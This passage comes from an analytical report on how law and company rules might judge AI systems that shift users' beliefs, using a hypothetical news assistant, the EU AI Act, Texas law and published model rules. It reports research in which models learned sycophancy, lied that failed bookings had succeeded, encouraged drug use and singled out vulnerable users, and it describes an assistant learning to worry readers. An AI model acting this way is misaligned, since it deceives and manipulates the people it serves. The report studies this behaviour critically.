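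| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the model without special instructions did about as badly as those whose model was instructed to confirm their guesses. They were five times less likely to find the rule than people who saw random sequences, and they became more confident, even though nobody had told the model to mislead them. The sequences chosen to confirm a guess also satisfied the true rule, so this is a case of curation.

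The game was abstract and the stakes were low, so the results may not apply to strongly held political beliefs. Also, 16% of people who saw random sequences dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. This could distort the comparison of confidence, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

### Manipulation learned from feedback

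Training on people's judgments is one source of sycophancy. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better, train a *reward model* to predict their choices, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree.

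In an idealised version of the training, each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to *e^(βr)*, where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* sets how strongly training favours higher-reward answers. Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a user's false belief 40% of the time, and that agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user. Training would raise the rate of agreement to 64% with *β* at 1, and to 83% with *β* at 2. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps are common and changed models' behaviour in every configuration they tested.

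Training a model directly on users' reactions can have worse results. In the 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues rewarded a small model for positive feedback from simulated users. It learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage drug use in users who were tempted by it. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such behaviour, the model learned to recognise them and behave well with everyone else. Further safety training and filters removed some of the harmful behaviour but sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

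The model in that experiment had clues about which users were vulnerable. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model has no way to distinguish users by what they want. They trained a model on conversations with simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault.

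For every ten-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers among the users in training, the model became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to side with people the forum had judged to be at fault. With no such users, it stayed at its original rate of about 34%. Asking to be told if they were wrong made no measurable difference for people, as the rate rose by 11 points among those who asked and 13 points among those who didn't. The trained model could still distinguish people who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it excused both more readily.

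Suppose a quarter of the news assistant's readers reward it for stories that confirm their fears, and it can't tell who they are. It might then learn to send such stories to everyone. The companies would not violate an intent-based standard that covered only their own aims. A standard that also covered the system's aims might prohibit the assistant's attempt to please the first quarter of readers, but the effect on the other three-quarters would be a by-product of that attempt. Zhang and colleagues measured what their model said, not what people came to believe, so an inspector would still need a trial to find out how much the other readers' beliefs had changed.

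Path-specific training is of limited help here. A thumbs-up reflects what a user thinks of an answer, so an objective that excluded every causal path through users' thinking would leave almost nothing to train on. The designer would have to separate the beliefs that make an answer seem useful from those the system must not exploit.

### The case for excusing side effects

One pilot bombs an arms factory, knowing that the blast will kill some people living nearby, and another bombs those people's homes to terrify the population. Many people judge the first pilot less harshly. Philosophers call the principle behind this judgment the doctrine of double effect and usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a foreseen harm that would be wrong to cause intentionally. By analogy, a publisher that reports on burglary to inform readers and regrets worrying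 them has done something different from one that sets out to frighten them.

There is also a practical reason to treat intended and unintended belief changes differently. An assistant that aims to alarm its readers will look for new ways to do so when they get used to reading about burglaries. If the alarm is only a side effect, the assistant has no reason to keep it going, and it may fade. This argument doesn't depend on whether software can have a guilty mind.

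A rule that excuses side effects also makes it easier to launch new products. Nobody can list in advance every belief that a news assistant might change, and testing for small shifts is expensive. A large company could afford to repeat the tests after every update, but a new competitor might not. If both were responsible for every shift, the competitor might never launch, and readers would lose any benefit from its assistant.

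### The case against

The double effect argument can excuse a side effect only if the publisher knows something about that effect. In its usual form, the doctrine requires that the harm be neither the goal nor the means, and that the good be important enough to justify the harm. A publisher that has never measured its readers' worry can't weigh that harm against the good.

The publisher's reasons make little difference to the reader. Someone who stops walking home through the park because she overestimates the danger gives up the same walk whether the assistant aimed to frighten her or only to be useful. If she votes for a police tax because of that belief, her vote counts the same either way. The pilot's victims die in both cases, so even people who accept the distinction often think that the first pilot owes their families something.

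Excusing side effects again gives the publisher a reason not to survey its readers. A path-specific objective could make this look respectable, because the publisher could show an inspector that training gave the assistant no incentive to change beliefs, then stop looking for changes. The publisher could also mark only party preference as delicate, leaving the assistant free to exploit readers' fear of crime. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

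When a publisher misses an update's effect on users, outsiders may also take a long time to notice it. *Playing with the dials of belief* considers a hypothetical update that makes AI assistants more soothing in political conversations. The update might weaken people's anger about policing more than their anger about taxes, if anger about policing had more often been treated as abusive in the training data. The designers would only have wanted to make conversations more hopeful, and few people outside the company would know that anything had changed.

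### Shifts that deserve no penalty

An effect-based standard has the opposite fault, because it can prohibit accidental changes that seem harmless. Suppose the assistant often recommends Vietnamese recipes because readers cook them, and after a year its readers feel six points warmer towards Vietnam. Nobody aimed at this or could easily have predicted it, and it is hard to see who has been harmed. If the limit were five points, an inspector who measured the change would still find the publisher in breach.

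Batista and Griffiths' number game also supports the objection that the standard penalises good teaching. Random sequences lowered people's confidence most but gave them the best chance of finding the rule. If the standard limited changes from first-round confidence to ten points, the random sequences would be the worst breach in the experiment, while the unmodified model and the one told to confirm people's guesses would both pass. A company that wanted to comply might make its assistant more sycophantic, because agreeing with people is a good way to keep their average belief unchanged.

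The result changes if random sequences are the baseline, because the unmodified model leaves people about 62 points more confident than random sequences would. That baseline would protect the more helpful system, but the regulator would have to know beforehand what a fair sample looks like. This was easy in a game with a known rule but is much harder for the news.

### What an operator should have foreseen

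A middle position holds operators responsible for side effects that they foresaw or reasonably should have foreseen. This standard is broader than oblique intent and close to negligence. It would excuse the Vietnamese recipes, but probably not a publisher that filled nearly half its digest with crime, since the publisher should have expected readers to worry.

A ChatGPT update from April 2025 shows how the test might work. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the update had made the model validate users' doubts and fuel their anger "in ways that were not intended". OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

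The update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said its changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Some experts had raised concerns about the chatbot's style before the release, but OpenAI had no targeted tests for excessive agreeableness, The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports. OpenAI released the update because its other tests looked good. Five months earlier, Williams and colleagues had published their warning about training on user feedback. An intent-based standard would probably excuse the company, but a foreseeability test might not.

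What an operator should foresee depends on which tests are available and how much they cost. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced a feature on the social network X in which Grok, an AI model, explains posts to users. On 78 posts about abortion, Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. The bias was no longer statistically significant when they removed the one that asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". That guideline doesn't mention abortion, so its writers may not have expected the result. But the experiment needed only public instructions and several thousand generated sentences, so X could have run it before release.

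Better tests will make more side effects foreseeable. Shapira and colleagues' work gives developers a way to check whether a reward favours agreement before they train on it. Zerhoudi (2026), in *OpenIIR*, offers a simulator for studying whether helpful curation unintentionally narrows the range of people's opinions, but does not report an answer. Passing the usual tests may not be enough, however, since standard measures of sycophancy and empathy largely missed the change that Zhang and colleagues found. A developer that relied on those measures in 2025 had a reasonable excuse, but that excuse became much weaker once their paper appeared in November 2026.

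A regulator would also have to decide how precisely a publisher must foresee a shift. Every publisher can foresee that its assistant will change some beliefs, so a test that required only that much foresight would excuse nobody. Almost none can foresee that trust in the police will fall by six points among readers over 50, so requiring that much precision would excuse nearly everyone. A workable test might be whether the publisher could have predicted the kind of belief affected, the direction of the shift and its rough size.

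The assistant may predict readers' reactions better than anyone at the publisher. If it can forecast that tomorrow's ten stories will make people more worried, the publisher could ask it for that forecast before sending them. A rule that ignored the assistant's ability to predict these effects would let a company delegate its choices to a capable system and then claim that its staff did not foresee the effects.

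Foreseeability also changes with time. The publisher may have had no reason to expect an eight-point rise in worry during the assistant's first six months, but once it has seen the trial results, it can't claim that about the next six. Even if the publisher is excused for the first period, it may still owe its readers a correction, because they remain eight points more worried than they would have been.

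## How existing laws and company rules use the two standards

Most rules now in force specify a method, a kind of harm, or both, and also require an aim or an effect. Whether they would apply to the news assistant often depends more on the method or harm specified than on which of the two standards they use.

Three versions of the assistant show how the rules differ. In the *ordered* version, the publisher tells it to favour crime stories so that readers will vote for a police tax. In the *learned* version, the publisher asks only for return visits, and the assistant learns that worried readers come back. In the *side-effect* version, it picks stories that readers find useful, and they become more worried anyway. The table shows how each version would probably fare under two EU laws, a Texas law, a US order on government purchasing, and the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have written for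 their own models. The two companies' rules matter only if the assistant runs on one of their models.

| Rule | What it forbids | Ordered | Learned | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Methods that distort decisions and cause significant harm | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| EU consumer law | Practices likely to mislead an average consumer | Depends on what the publisher promised | Same | Same |
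| Texas HB 149 | Aiming to make people harm themselves or others, or commit crimes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| US neutrality order | Deliberate, hidden partisan slants in AI sold to the government | Forbidden if the slant is partisan and hidden | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025 wording) | Steering towards the model's own agenda | Probably allowed | Arguably forbidden | Allowed |
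| Claude's constitution | Trying to create false impressions, and manipulative methods | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed but discouraged |

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide it into four conditions, and a regulator has to establish all of them:

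1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
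4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The regulator also needs a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Article means.

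The words "or the effect" were a late addition. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and only systems intended to change behaviour, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank. The final text does not require intent for the third condition. The second condition still requires a prohibited technique, and the description of one of the three kinds includes the word "purposefully".

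### Manipulation that nobody asked for

The Commission interprets "purposefully" broadly, to cover both techniques designed to control people's behaviour in a way that undermines their free choice and techniques that "objectively aim" to do so. No human has to intend this, because a system may learn such techniques from its training data, for which the Commission cites the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues, or from human feedback. The objective in the third condition can likewise belong to the provider, the company using the system, or the system itself. The learned version of the news assistant could therefore satisfy both conditions, even if nobody at the publisher wanted readers to worry.

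The side-effect version would probably not be prohibited, because the Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions wherever significant harm is reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't explain how to tell incidental behaviour from learned behaviour. Ward and colleagues' test, which separates means from side effects, is one way to do so. A provider that could have foreseen significant harm and took no precautions loses the exemption, which makes the rule similar to a negligence standard.

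Curation fits the three kinds of technique awkwardly. Readers see every story the assistant shows them, so the influence isn't subliminal in the ordinary sense. But the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to some content to stop people noticing other content. A regulator could argue that four crime stories on the front page distract readers from a report of falling burglaries further down. The argument is weaker if the assistant leaves the report out, because readers then have nothing on the page to overlook.

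The Commission defines deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or the effect of deceiving people. Its guidelines also mention that the Court of Justice has found that accurate information can mislead consumers if its presentation distorts their decisions. This would help a regulator against an assistant that never publishes a falsehood. However, the Commission mentions the finding when discussing distorted behaviour, where it recommends consumer law as a "source of inspiration", and not when defining deception. The publisher would say that a set of true and properly dated news stories contains no misleading information.

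### Likely effects and significant harm

The European Commission considers it enough that a technique is likely to distort behaviour, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for the effects. The regulator judges this likelihood from the circumstances, scientific knowledge and any information about the system's real-life influence. A randomised trial of the news assistant would be good evidence but isn't essential.

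The Article requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken, so a change in belief is not enough by itself. The assistant's readers may well take such decisions, for example to vote for the police tax or to stop walking home through the park. The Commission does mention the forming of opinions and beliefs when it describes how a technique can impair someone's judgement, but this does not remove the requirement of a decision.

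The case against the publisher would probably fail on the last condition, significant harm. The main kinds of harm are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Being eight points more worried about crime or paying a slightly higher tax is unlikely to qualify. The Commission counts harm that builds up over time and considers how many people a system affects. But it expects the effect on each individual to be material and significant, so a regulator could not meet the condition by adding up slight effects on a million readers. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that political targeting based on profiles of citizens could affect them significantly without causing significant harm in this sense.

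A more aggressive assistant could violate Article 5(1)(a), for example if it learned that a reader was alone and nervous late in the evening, sent him its most frightening stories then, and he eventually became too anxious to leave his home. The harm would be serious enough, and the timing would look much more like a manipulative technique than the choice of stories does. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. The Commission says that loneliness isn't such a situation, but that exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a).

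Publishers can also point to *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory text, which states that "common and legitimate commercial practices", for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. They could argue that putting crime on the front page is such a practice, since newspapers have done it for a long time.

### Scholars who think the Act requires intent

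Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that "purposefully" implies that a manipulative purpose must be proved, and that the Article covers only intentional manipulation. They conclude that it usually won't cover accurate but misleading answers, including flattery and selective framing. This reading is hard to reconcile with the words "or the effect", and the Commission rejects it outright. A court could still adopt it for the second condition, since "purposefully" is in the Act and the Commission's guidelines don't bind judges.

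Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, takes a position in between. He thinks a regulator would have to prove intention, but that under the Act people are taken to intend whatever they could reasonably have foreseen. He bases this partly on a recital in a 2023 draft. The final guidelines give him some support, because under them it matters whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. Even in the case of a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot, Krook considers purposeful manipulation "an exceptionally high bar".

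The disagreement matters less for the news assistant than for a chatbot like that one. The learned version passes at the second condition if Li and colleagues are right, and probably at the fourth if the Commission is right.

### Changes and enforcement up to December 2026

The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026 but did not change the ban on manipulation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

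The new bans show how a law can apply the two standards differently to providers and users, though they have no bearing on news. A provider breaks the bans if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly do so and has no adequate safeguards. A company or person using the system breaks them only by using it for that purpose, so accidental results don't count.

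Authorities have been able to enforce the bans in Article 5 since 2 August 2025. A year after the bans first applied, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them. It described enforcement as highly scattered, with several authorities sharing responsibility even within one country.

With some exceptions, the 2026 regulation makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its data and question its staff. A national authority would normally still supervise a publisher that built its news assistant on another company's model.

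### Consumer law and the average person

The Commission recommends a consumer law, the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as a guide. An authority applying it has to show that a practice is likely to lead an average consumer to a transactional decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made. It does not have to prove that the practice changed anyone's behaviour. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In a 2024 case, *Compass Banca*, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even this person's decisions.

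This test is effect-based but doesn't require anyone to measure a shift in beliefs. The European Commission stresses that the test isn't statistical, so an authority need not show that the practice would sway some percentage of consumers, although it may use behavioural research. An official could act before an assistant had misled anyone, and without recruiting thousands of readers for a trial. But two officials could read the same ten stories, disagree about how an average reader would react, and have no agreed limit to settle it. The test may also allow a slant that a circumspect reader would notice, even if most actual readers don't.

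The effect on an average reader is a poor basis for judging a system that shows everyone something different. For the AI Act, the Commission therefore suggests considering the average member of the group the system targets. If the manipulation is highly personalised, authorities may consider its effect on a specific person.

The main obstacle to applying consumer law to the news assistant is the word "transactional", because voting for a police tax isn't a purchase. However, the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive counts continuing to scroll through a feed as a transactional decision, so the law might also cover return visits. An authority would have its best case if the publisher advertised "the ten most important stories of the day" but chose whichever stories made readers come back. The description of the service would be false even if every story were true, and the publisher's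 reasons for the slant would make no difference.

American consumer law is similar. Since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission's policy has been to treat a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their choices, even if the company did not mean to mislead them.

### Texas and the intentional aim

Texas uses an intent-based standard in its ban on AI manipulation. HB 149, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids people to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person" to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime. None of the three versions of the news assistant does this, so a publisher could admit in writing that it wanted to frighten readers into voting for a tax and still comply.

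The Texas rule does not require a manipulative technique or actual harm. A developer who built a chatbot to encourage self-harm would break it even if every user ignored the chatbot. The EU ban might not cover the same chatbot if harm was never likely.

In one of the Commission's examples, a company offers a well-being chatbot to keep people healthy, but the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The Commission considers the chatbot prohibited if the company could have expected some users to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, and took no proper precautions. The same chatbot would not meet Texas's intent standard, because nobody intentionally aimed at the harm.

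HB 149 takes the same approach to discrimination. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, a disparate impact, meaning a worse effect on one group than on others, can be part of the evidence for that intent but is not enough on its own to show it. Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the law, and a company first gets 60 days to correct the problem.

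### The US order on ideological neutrality

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, covers large language models that federal agencies buy. Under the order, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user asked for those judgments or can easily find out about them. In December 2025 the White House budget office instructed agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts.

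Suppose an agency buys the news assistant for its staff. In the ordered version, the publisher deliberately built in a slant towards one side of a dispute about taxes and policing. If that slant counts as a partisan judgment and the publisher hides it, the assistant breaches the order. In the learned version, nobody intentionally encoded a slant, but the same principle also requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan tools, which describes how a model behaves, whatever its developer intended. An agency could use those words to complain about an accidental slant, though it would have to show that an excess of crime stories is partisan and not merely unbalanced.

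The order lets vendors disclose a model's ideological judgments by sharing documents such as its instructions, specifications or test results, and it discourages agencies from demanding the model's internal parameters. The publisher might therefore comply by telling the agency's staff "we favour crime stories", even if their beliefs shifted just as much. Disclosure may not reduce the effect, since warning people about the bias made no difference in the larger of the writing-assistant studies. Under an effect-based standard, a warning would count in the publisher's favour only if it reduced the effect on beliefs.

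### OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, and use them in training. Outsiders can't enforce these rules, and a developer can't be fined just because its model breaks one. But the rules describe what the news assistant does more closely than any of the laws do.

Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model was never to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". The possible means of steering it listed were psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. The rule explicitly covers selective presentation, but only when it serves the model's own agenda, so the standard is intent-based.

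The learned version of the assistant arguably breaks that rule. The publisher asked for return visits, but the plan to get them by worrying readers came from the assistant. The ordered version is easier to defend, because the agenda is the publisher's, and the 2025 text gave companies building on OpenAI's models considerable freedom to shape what those models say.

A separate rule limited that freedom in politics by prohibiting content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group for political ends. It still allowed political persuasion addressed to a general audience. Under that rule, the publisher could have had the assistant send every reader the same ten stories in support of the police tax, but not pick out elderly people living alone and send them reports of attacks on pensioners. The rule restricted the method of persuasion, regardless of how many readers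 changed their minds.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation, with honesty and human agency among its other values. For the news assistant, this raises the question of whose intent should come first, that of the publisher, who gives the instructions, or that of the readers, who want to know what is happening in their city.

### Claude's constitution

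In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution, a long document that sets out rules for its Claude models. It asks Claude never to try to create false impressions of the world, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. A Claude model that gave four of ten places to crime stories to make the city seem more dangerous than it is would break this rule, even if every story was accurate. The word "try" makes the rule intent-based, and it is unusually broad for such a rule because it covers the choice of true information and applies even when no harm results.

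The constitution also restricts methods. Claude may change people's beliefs by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making sound arguments, and it may appeal to emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This distinction would allow one report of a real wave of burglaries that alarms readers who live nearby, but not a steady supply of such reports chosen because alarm is habit-forming.

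Companies that build products on Claude can narrow or adjust its behaviour, but the constitution doesn't allow them to turn Claude against the people it is serving. Claude should therefore refuse the instruction in the ordered version. It would have much less reason to refuse a publisher that did not disclose its purpose and asked for "more local crime, which our readers enjoy".

Anthropic also shows some concern for effects. In its constitution, it asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives and to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks to so many people that slight nudges could have an outsized influence on society. That is a reason to avoid even unintended slant, but the constitution sets no baseline or limit and includes no instruction to measure what readers believe.

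The constitution also warns Claude that it may be manipulating someone if it is influencing them in a way it would not be comfortable telling them about. The learned version of the assistant would fail this check, since few readers would be happy to hear "I chose these stories because you come back when you are worried". The side-effect version would pass because it doesn't know it is worrying its readers and so has nothing to disclose.

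## Combined standards and whether they could be permanent

A rule against steering doesn't have to rely on aims alone or on effects alone. The EU's ban already accepts either one for part of its test, and a regulator could combine them in other ways. The combinations give different verdicts on four cases, in which the limit is five points:

- *Successful plot*: the publisher tells the news assistant to frighten readers, and their worry about crime rises by eight points.
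- *Failed plot*: the publisher gives the same order, but readers' worry doesn't change.
- *Careless publisher*: the assistant picks stories that readers find useful, the publisher never checks how they affect readers, and worry rises by eight points.
- *Recipes*: the assistant recommends Vietnamese recipes, and readers become six points warmer towards Vietnam, which nobody could easily have predicted.

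| Rule | Successful plot | Failed plot | Careless publisher | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim or effect is enough | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Both are required | Breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Effect triggers an inquiry into aims | Breach if the inquiry finds the aim | No inquiry | No breach | No breach |
| Effect is presumed a breach unless the publisher proves it took care | Breach | No breach | Breach | No breach if the publisher has proof |
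| Effect is a breach, and an aim raises the penalty | Heavy penalty | No breach | Ordinary penalty | Ordinary penalty |

If either an aim or an effect is enough for a breach, a publisher can escape only by hiding its aim and keeping the shift in beliefs small. But the recipes would then count as a breach, although it is hard to see what their publisher did wrong. Requiring both an aim and an effect protects the recipes, but it also clears the failed plot and the careless publisher. It would also let a publisher that hides its aim well shift beliefs as far as it liked.

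Mistakes in the evidence add to these errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 assistants aim to worry readers and succeed, while the other 900 do neither. An audit of aims and a trial of effects each correctly flag 80% of the 100 and wrongly flag 5% of the 900, and their mistakes are independent. If one flag is enough for a ban, the regulator catches 96 of the 100 and wrongly bans about 88 of the others. If a ban requires both flags, it catches 64 and wrongly bans about two. In practice the mistakes may not be independent, since an assistant that is good at hiding its aim might also be good at avoiding changes in the beliefs that surveys measure.

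Using the trial to decide whose aims to investigate leads to the same verdicts as requiring both intent and effect, but with much less work. The regulator would audit only the 125 assistants the trial flagged, instead of all 1,000. It would never investigate an attempt to steer beliefs that failed, or one that succeeded but stayed under the limit.

A presumption of breach shifts the burden of proof to the publisher. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert 2026) supports one for opaque systems that cause a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. If two crime stories a day would have raised worry by three points instead of eight and left readers just as satisfied, the news publisher would lose. A US Senate bill of December 2023 took a similar approach to AI and securities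 law. According to *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin 2024), it would make people liable for violations regardless of intent unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

If a publisher had to prove that its assistant had no aim of worrying readers, it would almost always fail, for the same reasons that inspectors struggle to prove that the assistant had such an aim. Proving that it took care would be easier, but that requirement favours companies that keep good records. A small publisher might lose because it was careful but wrote nothing down. A large publisher might win by producing records of many tests, even if those tests had little influence on its decisions.

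The last combination resembles American copyright law, under which a company can infringe without intending to, but "willful" infringement can cost it up to $150,000 per work. A publisher that concealed its aim could avoid the higher penalty but would still pay the ordinary one. The recipes would still be a breach, though a small fine would make that mistake less costly. To cover the failed plot, lawmakers would have to add a separate offence of attempting to steer.

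### Negligence and strict liability

Under *negligence*, people are liable for harm if they took less care than a reasonable person would have. Under *strict liability*, they are liable no matter how careful they were. An effect-based standard with a fixed limit is a form of strict liability, while the test of what an operator should have foreseen is close to negligence.

Suppose a trial of the news assistant would cost $50,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a slant that would otherwise do $1 million of harm. Skipping the trial saves $50,000 at an expected cost of $100,000, so a court could reasonably call that negligent. If the publisher runs the trial and fixes what it finds, but the assistant still worries readers, the publisher owes nothing under negligence but pays under strict liability. Under strict liability, the regulator doesn't have to work out what a careful publisher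 would have done, which is difficult when the system is opaque. The publisher also has a reason to drop crime coverage.

These sums depend on someone being able to put a price on eight points of worry. Courts routinely value physical injuries and can usually identify who was injured, but no experiment can show which readers the assistant changed. Hilbert suggests pooled funds for AI harms whose causes are uncertain. One of his models is the American vaccine injury fund, which is financed by a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements that don't determine whether the vaccine caused the injury. A similar levy on news assistants could be based on the average shift and the number of readers, and could fund independent reporting, although the rate per point would be fairly arbitrary.

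### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do, so a law that depends on intention might give immunity to anyone who uses AI. They propose that the law either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or ignore intention and hold the people behind the program to a standard of conduct. That standard would usually be reasonable care, but it would be higher where a human doing the same job would owe more, because nobody should be able to reduce their duty by replacing a person with software.

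If a court presumed that the assistant intended every foreseeable effect, it would not need to ask whether readers' worry was a means or a side effect. A publisher that asked only for return visits and one that wanted useful stories would both be in breach if they should have expected readers to worry. The rule would still be written in terms of intention, but it would work like negligence and would apply whether or not Ward and colleagues are right that software can have intentions.

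Ayres and Balkin also answer the main argument for requiring proof of a guilty mind in cases about speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats online understood that his messages were threatening, because people might otherwise censor themselves for fear of crossing the line by accident. Ayres and Balkin reply that AI programs have no liberty to protect and cannot be scared into censoring themselves. They add that listeners' interest in hearing AI speech doesn't justify a special standard either, since the law doesn't protect malicious libel just because people want to read it.

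This reply is less convincing for the news assistant, because the law can chill its publisher even if it can't chill the software. A publisher facing fines for causing foreseeable worry might tell the assistant to avoid crime, and readers would then learn less about their city. A safe harbour, which protects companies that take specified precautions, would reduce this danger. Ayres and Balkin propose one for copyright, where a filter can block copied text. Sufficient precautions are harder to specify when the harm is a lopsided selection of true stories.

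In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) prefer to decide case by case, weighing several factors, whether the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They draw on experiments in which AI agents kept to goals and developed their own strategies. This approach would let a court distinguish an assistant that persistently tries to alarm readers from one that alarms them incidentally, but the court would need the difficult audits that Ayres and Balkin want to make unnecessary.

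Opacity also raises a question for negligence, because a developer can say that nobody could have predicted how its system would cause harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility. On that view, it would be enough that a system rewarded for return visits might foreseeably distort what readers believe. The news publisher need not have foreseen that worried readers would return more often and that the assistant would exploit this.

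### Grading responsibility by intent

Hilbert starts from the opposite premise to Ayres and Balkin, that many intentions go into an AI system, all of them human. Different people choose what the system is trained to maximise, its training data, its instructions and who will use it. Users add their own requests, and somebody has a duty to watch for harm after release. Hilbert would trace each of these decisions and grade responsibility by how specific the person's intent was and what they knew or should have known. The grades run from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. Especially dangerous systems would carry strict liability, much as keeping a wild animal does.

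His analogy is a manufacturer of dice. If it puts the same number on every side of a die, it knows what will come up. If it makes a fair die, it has chosen the range of outcomes but not any particular roll, so its responsibility for a harmful roll depends on whether it should have foreseen it. The publisher that orders frightening stories is like the maker of the first die, and the one that rewards return visits is like the maker of the second, except that its die is weighted, which a trial would have revealed.

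Hilbert's approach helps to divide responsibility when a developer, a publisher and a reader who keeps asking for crime news have all contributed. But it stretches the word "intent". Someone can choose to maximise return visits without intending to make readers worry, and at the lower grades Hilbert is asking what people should have foreseen rather than what they intended. His claim that the chain of human intent never breaks can therefore be true even when beliefs shift in a way nobody intended.

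American courts have begun to examine design choices in this way. In a case about social media's harm to young people, the claims that survived concerned features such as beauty filters and engagement maximisation rather than users' posts. According to Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in ongoing litigation over social media and AI, the jury found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" and awarded punitive damages. The verdict suggests that an intent-based rule can succeed against the makers of opaque software, at least when an identifiable person is injured.

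### Rules about the process

A regulator could avoid having to assess either aims or beliefs by regulating how a system selects and presents information. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, want developers to pay more attention to the techniques AI uses. They argue that people agree more readily on which techniques are manipulative than on which outcomes are harmful, because outcomes depend on the person. For example, advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is underweight. They also think techniques are easier to act on, and that removing manipulative ones would prevent many bad outcomes.

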